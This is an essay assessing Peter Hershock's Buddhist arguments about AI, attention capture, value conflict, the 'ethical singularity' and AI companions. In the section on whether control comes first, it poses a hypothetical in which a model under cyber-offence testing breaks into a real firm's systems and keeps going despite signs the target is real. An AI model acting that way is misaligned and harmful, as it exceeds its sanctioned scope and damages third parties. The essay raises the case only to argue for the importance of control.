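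At Harvard, Hershock told a story about a friend who left her wedding ring in a hotel bathroom. She and her husband talked about it in their rental car, and when they went online at the next hotel, they saw advertisements for wedding bands. He told the audience the car had been listening. His only evidence was the coincidence, but he didn't need more, because people reveal plenty about themselves through what they search for and buy.

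His idea of colonization had changed a good deal since 1999. Television gave everybody the same programmes and, in Bali, stories that were not their own, whereas the new systems give each person more of what that person already wants. Hershock calls this domination "through choice and craving". He compares it to the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between empires, except that companies and governments now compete over consciousness instead of land. He argues that governments accept the data collection because it gives them powers of surveillance too. The 1999 book describes technologies with a built-in bias, but by 2020 he is writing about technologies that learn. He says these technologies also act on people, who have become their "patients" as well as their users.

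At Harvard, Hershock replied to the objection that this isn't colonization because people are getting what they asked for. He said that at sixty-five he would not want the values he held at sixteen still being fed back to him. People outgrow their wants partly by meeting things they didn't choose, and a system that learns from their past choices will show them fewer such things.

He also has a Buddhist reason for distrusting a life of satisfied wants. To become good at getting what they want, people need practice at wanting, and wanting something means feeling the lack of it. The better they become, the more often they feel that something is missing. He does not condemn all desire. He thinks a teacher benefits from wanting her students to surpass her, because she has to become a better teacher. The argument works well for an endless video feed but less well for one of his own examples, clothes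 cut to fit from a scan of the buyer's body, because someone who gets a coat that fits may stop looking for one.

### From attention to freedom

The October 2020 working paper extends the argument from attention to freedom. Hershock starts from the idea that attention lets people notice how a situation is changing and anticipate what could or should happen next. Their intentions then turn this anticipation into action. A strong enough craving interrupts the process by fixing their attention on what they lack. Companies that can keep stirring up and satisfying cravings therefore strongly influence what people notice, and so what they can intend. In Hershock's words, "without freedom of attention, there is no freedom of intention". People in this position might have more options than anyone in history, but habit and craving would determine their choices, which would be no different from compulsion.

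The first part of this is hard to deny, since nobody can intend something that never crosses their mind. But the conclusion about compulsion follows only if algorithms capture attention almost completely. Hershock admits that they don't, and that musicians, magicians and religious leaders have always competed for attention. He answers that algorithms do this with new speed, scale and precision. That is a good reason to think people are becoming less free, but it doesn't show how much less. Hershock relies on argument here and doesn't measure how far a feed changes what people intend to do.

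In the *Hualin* article, he recommends attention training, the meditative practice of directing one's mind deliberately, as a kind of vaccine. He told his Harvard audience that he had never owned a television and that this had helped his attention a lot, which suggests that a determined person can regain some of it. But he does not think individual effort is enough. He told AI & Faith that people should also try "data strikes", in which they would together withhold the data that AI companies need to improve their systems. A strike would require a great many users to give up something they enjoy and act on a shared purpose, which would take more freedom-of-attention than Hershock fears they have.

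## Hershock's argument about AI alignment and risk

In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology*, Hershock (2021) combines his account of attention with his Buddhist ethics. After short introductions to Buddhism and to AI, he describes "total attention capture and control" as a future to avoid. He then looks to Confucian, Socratic and Buddhist thought for an ethics suited to AI, and ends with two chapters on changing course through data governance and education.

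Hershock put the book's argument most bluntly in his 2022 conversation with Richard. He said the greatest threat is that AI will amplify the conflicts among human values, not that it will drift away from them. He pointed out that people have committed genocide because of what they believed, and have built enough nuclear weapons to make the earth uninhabitable. His first teacher, Seung Sahn, used to call human beings "the number one bad animal". AI that embodied their values would be, Hershock said, "a profoundly frightening prospect".

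### Problems and predicaments

Hershock's argument depends on a distinction between problems and predicaments. People have a problem when their usual means no longer achieve an end they agree on. They can say in advance what would count as a solution, and then look for one. They have a predicament when their own ends conflict. Nobody can define a solution in advance, because whatever serves one end will damage another. Hershock says people can only "resolve" a predicament, by understanding where the conflict comes from and committing themselves to a different set of values.

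His usual example is climate change. Carbon emissions from cars are a problem, and hybrid and electric cars are an effective solution. But even if a country replaced all its cars, its citizens would still disagree about how much growth to give up, who should pay, and what to do about a town that depends on its coal mine. At Harvard in 2020, Hershock said that people had understood the danger for fifty years and had the science and engineering to act on it. He blamed their failure to act on conflicts among environmental, economic, political and cultural values.

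The line between problems and predicaments is less firm than Hershock suggests. When clean power costs more than coal, a voter who cares most about her income and a voter who cares most about the climate want different power stations. If clean power becomes cheaper, they can want the same one without changing their values. Governments may also all want a stable climate and still wait for one another to pay for it, which is more a failure to coordinate than a clash of values. Hershock is right that engineers can't settle who should bear the costs, but they can make a predicament much smaller, and AI may help them do it. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) accepts that AI could help to end hunger and give everyone access to health care.

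### From conflicting values to dangerous AI

*AI as Karmic Accelerator*, an essay on the Buddhism & AI Initiative's site, gives the clearest step-by-step version of the argument. It has no named author; according to the byline, Hershock's scholarship only informed it, and the Initiative was a partner in writing it. The essay therefore shows how his colleagues use his ideas and may not always give his own view.

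The Buddhism & AI Initiative argues that human values conflict and that technologies scale up whatever people value, including the conflicts. Technologies also change what people value. People adopted video calls to work together at a distance, and now that remote work is normal, they value meeting in person less. AI has a greater effect on values because it learns. Its training data consists of what people thought was worth recording, so it reflects what they have cared about and disagreed on. AI systems use this data to predict what people want and, increasingly, to influence what they want next. The Initiative concludes that AI will make the world's predicaments worse unless people deliberately design it to help resolve them.

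Hershock calls such a system a "karmic accelerator". He argues that AI speeds up karma, the effect of people's values on their later lives, as industrial machines sped up what people could do to the material world. Readers who don't believe in karma can take this as a claim about feedback. People's choices train the system, its recommendations shape their next choices, and the cycle runs much faster than it did when only parents, neighbours and newspapers were involved.

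Hershock thinks alignment is not enough. In a 2025 essay, he distinguishes the alignment "problem" of getting AI to deliver what its designers and users want from the alignment "predicament", which is that those wants conflict. For example, two neighbours arguing over a fence might each have an AI assistant that serves its owner perfectly. Each assistant finds more precedents and writes sharper letters than its owner could, so the quarrel gets worse even though both assistants are aligned.

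But either assistant could suggest a compromise that both neighbours had missed. People value settling quarrels as well as winning them, and an AI aligned with all their values would scale up fairness and compromise too. Which values it strengthens depends a good deal on what its makers reward. Hershock complains that digital platforms reward competition, convenience, choice and control. That makes his conclusion believable for AI that companies build to hold people's attention, but less so for AI in general.

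### The ethical singularity

Hershock calls ethics "the art of human course correction", by which he means that people use their collective intelligence to judge their aims as well as their methods. The ethical singularity is the point at which they can no longer do so. Past it, he told Richard, people would have no more chance of escaping their conflicts than light has of escaping a black hole. At Harvard he had also offered a milder definition, borrowed from mathematics, as the point where evaluating value systems becomes infinitely important. Under that definition, people urgently need to examine their values, but it is not yet too late to do so.

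He also describes two ways of getting there that don't obviously lead to the same place. In one, AI intensifies conflict. In the other, it gives people exactly what they want, until each of them ends up in a "karmic cul-de-sac", a pleasant life in which nobody has to learn from a mistake. The connection seems to be that these contented people could avoid ever meeting anyone who disagrees with them about how to live, and so get out of practice at handling disagreements that would still exist. Hershock fears they would lose practice at other things too. People already leave remembering and finding their way to machines, and he thinks parenting and governing could follow.

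The Initiative calls its version a "karmic singularity" and emphasizes the loss of freedom more. It describes gradual disempowerment in which people hand over one kind of decision after another until they can no longer deliberate well enough to take any of them back.

Hershock doesn't explain how anyone could tell that a society had passed the point of no return. In 2020 he thought the process would take perhaps ten or twenty years. He gave the same figures in 2022, and in 2025 he wrote that AI's risks would probably become real within one or two decades. None of these periods has run out, but the deadline has moved later with each estimate.

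### Whether control comes first

Many people who work on alignment have a more basic worry, that an AI might do something nobody involved wanted. If it does, it hardly matters whose values its makers chose. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computer systems. The company tells the model that every target is simulated, but accidentally leaves the model connected to the internet. The model then breaks into a real firm's system and continues despite signs that the firm is real.

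Nobody in this case wants the harm, and it doesn't come from two groups wanting different things. Hershock could reply that companies test powerful models under the pressure of competition, one of the values he blames. Even so, a model that recognised that a system was real and stopped would prevent the damage, without anyone having to resolve the issue of competition first.

Hershock's own proposal needs this kind of control, because people who want AI to help them resolve predicaments must be able to get it to do that and to tell when it is doing something else. In the *Hualin* article, he admitted that it was unclear whether it was technically possible to give AI values that promote justice. The Initiative's essay also accepts that engineers have to solve AI safety problems, including agents that stray from what their users wanted. It warns that people who think only about accidents and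 misuse will approve the technology as a whole without asking what it does to society.

On this reading, alignment is necessary but not sufficient. That position is reasonable, but it is weaker than what Hershock said at Harvard, where he called the effort to align AI with human values "a really good response to the wrong concern".

### How far AI can change what people value

The claim that AI reshapes values, and doesn't only amplify them, is harder to assess. In the 2025 essay, Hershock says the attention economy can both predict what people believe and want, and produce patterns of thought and action. Good recommendations are a familiar example of prediction. But a system can predict what someone will want without having made her want it, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the system produces patterns of thought and action.

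In the *Hualin* article, Hershock mentions the use of social media to influence the Brexit vote and the 2016 US presidential election as a hint of what is possible. Attempts to sway voters don't show how many changed their minds, and a voter can change her mind about a candidate without changing her values.

Hershock worries most about influence that people don't notice. In *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, a Buddhistdoor Global feature he wrote before a conference in Taipei, he compares algorithms to electrodes in the brain, which can make people act and then claim the action as their own. But an electrode produces a movement directly, whereas a feed can only show people content, and they scroll past much of it.

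Hershock could reply that small influences may add up when a system repeats them every day for years, and that the systems he describes meet little resistance because they give people more of what they already want. He is also thinking partly of children who will never know a world without a virtual friend, whom he calls "synthetically socialized". A short experiment could not measure the effects of growing up that way. These are good reasons to take his claim seriously, but they aren't evidence that he is right.

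AI that argues openly doesn't take away freedom-of-attention in Hershock's sense, because listeners can still answer the argument or walk away. But a company or government that owned an AI more persuasive than any human debater would have a great deal of power, even if it never hid what it was doing.

### How near general AI is

Hershock's priorities also depended on how soon he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told his Harvard audience that AGI, which can match people across most kinds of mental work, might be 50, 200 or 1,000 years away, and that nobody knew. He thought it prudent to prepare, because the change would be extraordinarily fast once it came. But he called AGI "a long distant worry" in the *Hualin* article, and in 2022 he still expected the ethical singularity to come long before it.

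That forecast now looks wrong. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, which was enough for a gold medal. The Initiative's essay also points out that AI agents can act for longer and longer without human oversight. It is still debatable whether today's systems count as general AI, but it no longer makes sense to plan as if general AI were generations away.

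The amplification of conflict may be as serious as Hershock thought, but his reason for dealing with it first no longer holds. If both dangers are expected within the same few years, people have to work on them at the same time.

Hershock seems to have moved in this direction. In the abstract of a talk he gave at American University after leaving the ASDP directorship, he calls the existential risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "undeniable". *AI, Agency, and Alignment*, the Contemplative Sciences Center's notice for another of his talks, describes his approach as a "middle path" between people who expect AI to bring effortless choice and people who think it threatens humanity.

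### What Hershock would do

Hershock opposes a single global code of ethics for AI because, he says, every ethical system has blind spots and machines would spread them everywhere. He gave AI & Faith an example from his own tradition, in which Buddhists long treated women as subordinate to men, and warned against building any period's morality into technology. Similarly, when Richard suggested that schools should teach the young what to do, Hershock replied that earlier generations would have told their descendants to keep burning fossil fuels and to educate women for the home. This is his best argument against aligning AI with present values, and it doesn't depend on Buddhist beliefs. It also gives engineers a practical goal, since people can revise an AI's values later only if the AI doesn't prevent it.

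Hershock wants not a single code but an "ecosystem" of ethical systems, in which Buddhists, Confucians, liberals, Muslims, Indigenous peoples and others draw on one another's differences. In his view, consulting many stakeholders would not be enough, because it gives only variety, not diversity in the special sense he had worked out by 2012.

Other scholars have used ecological language for the same subject. Hershock and the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom are among the many co-authors of *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024). Hongladarom had already published a fourteen-page review of Hershock's book, *A Review of Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2022), in the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics*.

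An ecosystem is a better model for long conversations than for decisions such as whether a company's AI will help a stranger make a weapon. The company has to decide that now, and most people would want the answer to be the same in every country. Hershock doesn't say who should decide when the traditions disagree. He told Richard that what comes next "will have to be improvised".

Hershock wants designers to build AI that supports skilled human activities instead of replacing them, rewards concentration over distraction, and leaves people freer to direct their attention and form their own intentions. He also wants digital environments where people can get better at appreciating and contributing to one another's lives. An AI tutor designed this way might ask a student to try a problem before showing her the answer. Companies that earn money from attention have little reason to build most of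 this, so he looks to users to pressure them. Besides the data strikes he recommends, users can try "digital fasting", or staying offline for a time.

He also wants education to teach children to be present, through meditation, prayer or some other practice. He thinks schools should awaken a passion for the hard work of making knowledge one's own, which he distinguishes from looking up information. He says there can be no universal curriculum for this, because the Buddha improvised with each student. This may be good teaching, but it is slow, since a child who starts school in 2026 will finish in the late 2030s, well into the period in which Hershock expected the ethical singularity.

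### Consciousness, evolution and AI companions

In *Consciousness Mattering* (2023), Hershock supported his view of karma with a theory of consciousness. As the *Buddhistdoor* feature explains, he thinks consciousness is a relation between living things and their surroundings, whereas many scientists and philosophers think the brain produces it. In his view, brains and bodies are what consciousness has left behind over the course of evolution. He compares them to roads and railways, which exist because people travelled and which then affect where people can travel. He compares languages and cultures to traffic laws, which also shape travel but aren't physical. If he is right, digital platforms are a new part of the same infrastructure, so companies that redesign them also redesign people's minds.

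He supports this with studies in which meditation was associated with a loosening of established brain networks, and in which people's brain activity synchronized when they collaborated but not when they competed. These findings don't settle the question, since someone who thinks the brain produces consciousness would also expect a change in experience to come with a change in the brain. Hershock's case about AI doesn't depend on the theory, because people who think the mind is nothing more than the brain can worry just as much about who directs their attention.

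The theory matters more to his recent writing on evolution. In *AI, Consciousness, and the Evolutionary Frontier*, Hershock (2025) begins by granting that reductive science has brought real technological advances and that AI has undeniable power to solve problems. According to the Society for Asian and Comparative Philosophy's *Keynote Speaker*, a notice of a talk he gave that year, he invited his audience to see the existential risks of climate disruption and general AI as incentives that might push humanity into an ethical turn as large as the one from biological to cultural evolution. In the title of his American University talk, he asks whether AI is an "existential risk or evolutionary opportunity".

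Hershock's own example counts against this attractive idea. He has said for years that people have known about climate change for half a century without committing to stop it. He would need to explain why the danger from AI, which he expects to arrive faster and to weaken people's judgement as it does, would lead them to commit when climate change did not.

In *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, an April essay for Georgetown University, Hershock (2026) discusses AI companions. He writes that about a third of young American adults ask AI for help with their personal lives, a quarter use chatbots as friends, and a tenth say they have used one as a girlfriend or boyfriend. In his view, the attention economy is becoming an "attachment economy". He adds that heavier chatbot use is associated with more loneliness, less social contact and more emotional dependence. These are correlations, and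 lonely people may be more likely to talk to chatbots in the first place.

AI companions give Hershock's claim about reshaping values a more plausible mechanism than recommendations do. A user talks to a companion openly and at length, and may come to trust it like a friend. A company could use that trust to argue its case openly, though most companies that sell companions are probably not trying to change anyone's politics. Hershock's figures show how many people use chatbots, not whether their values change.
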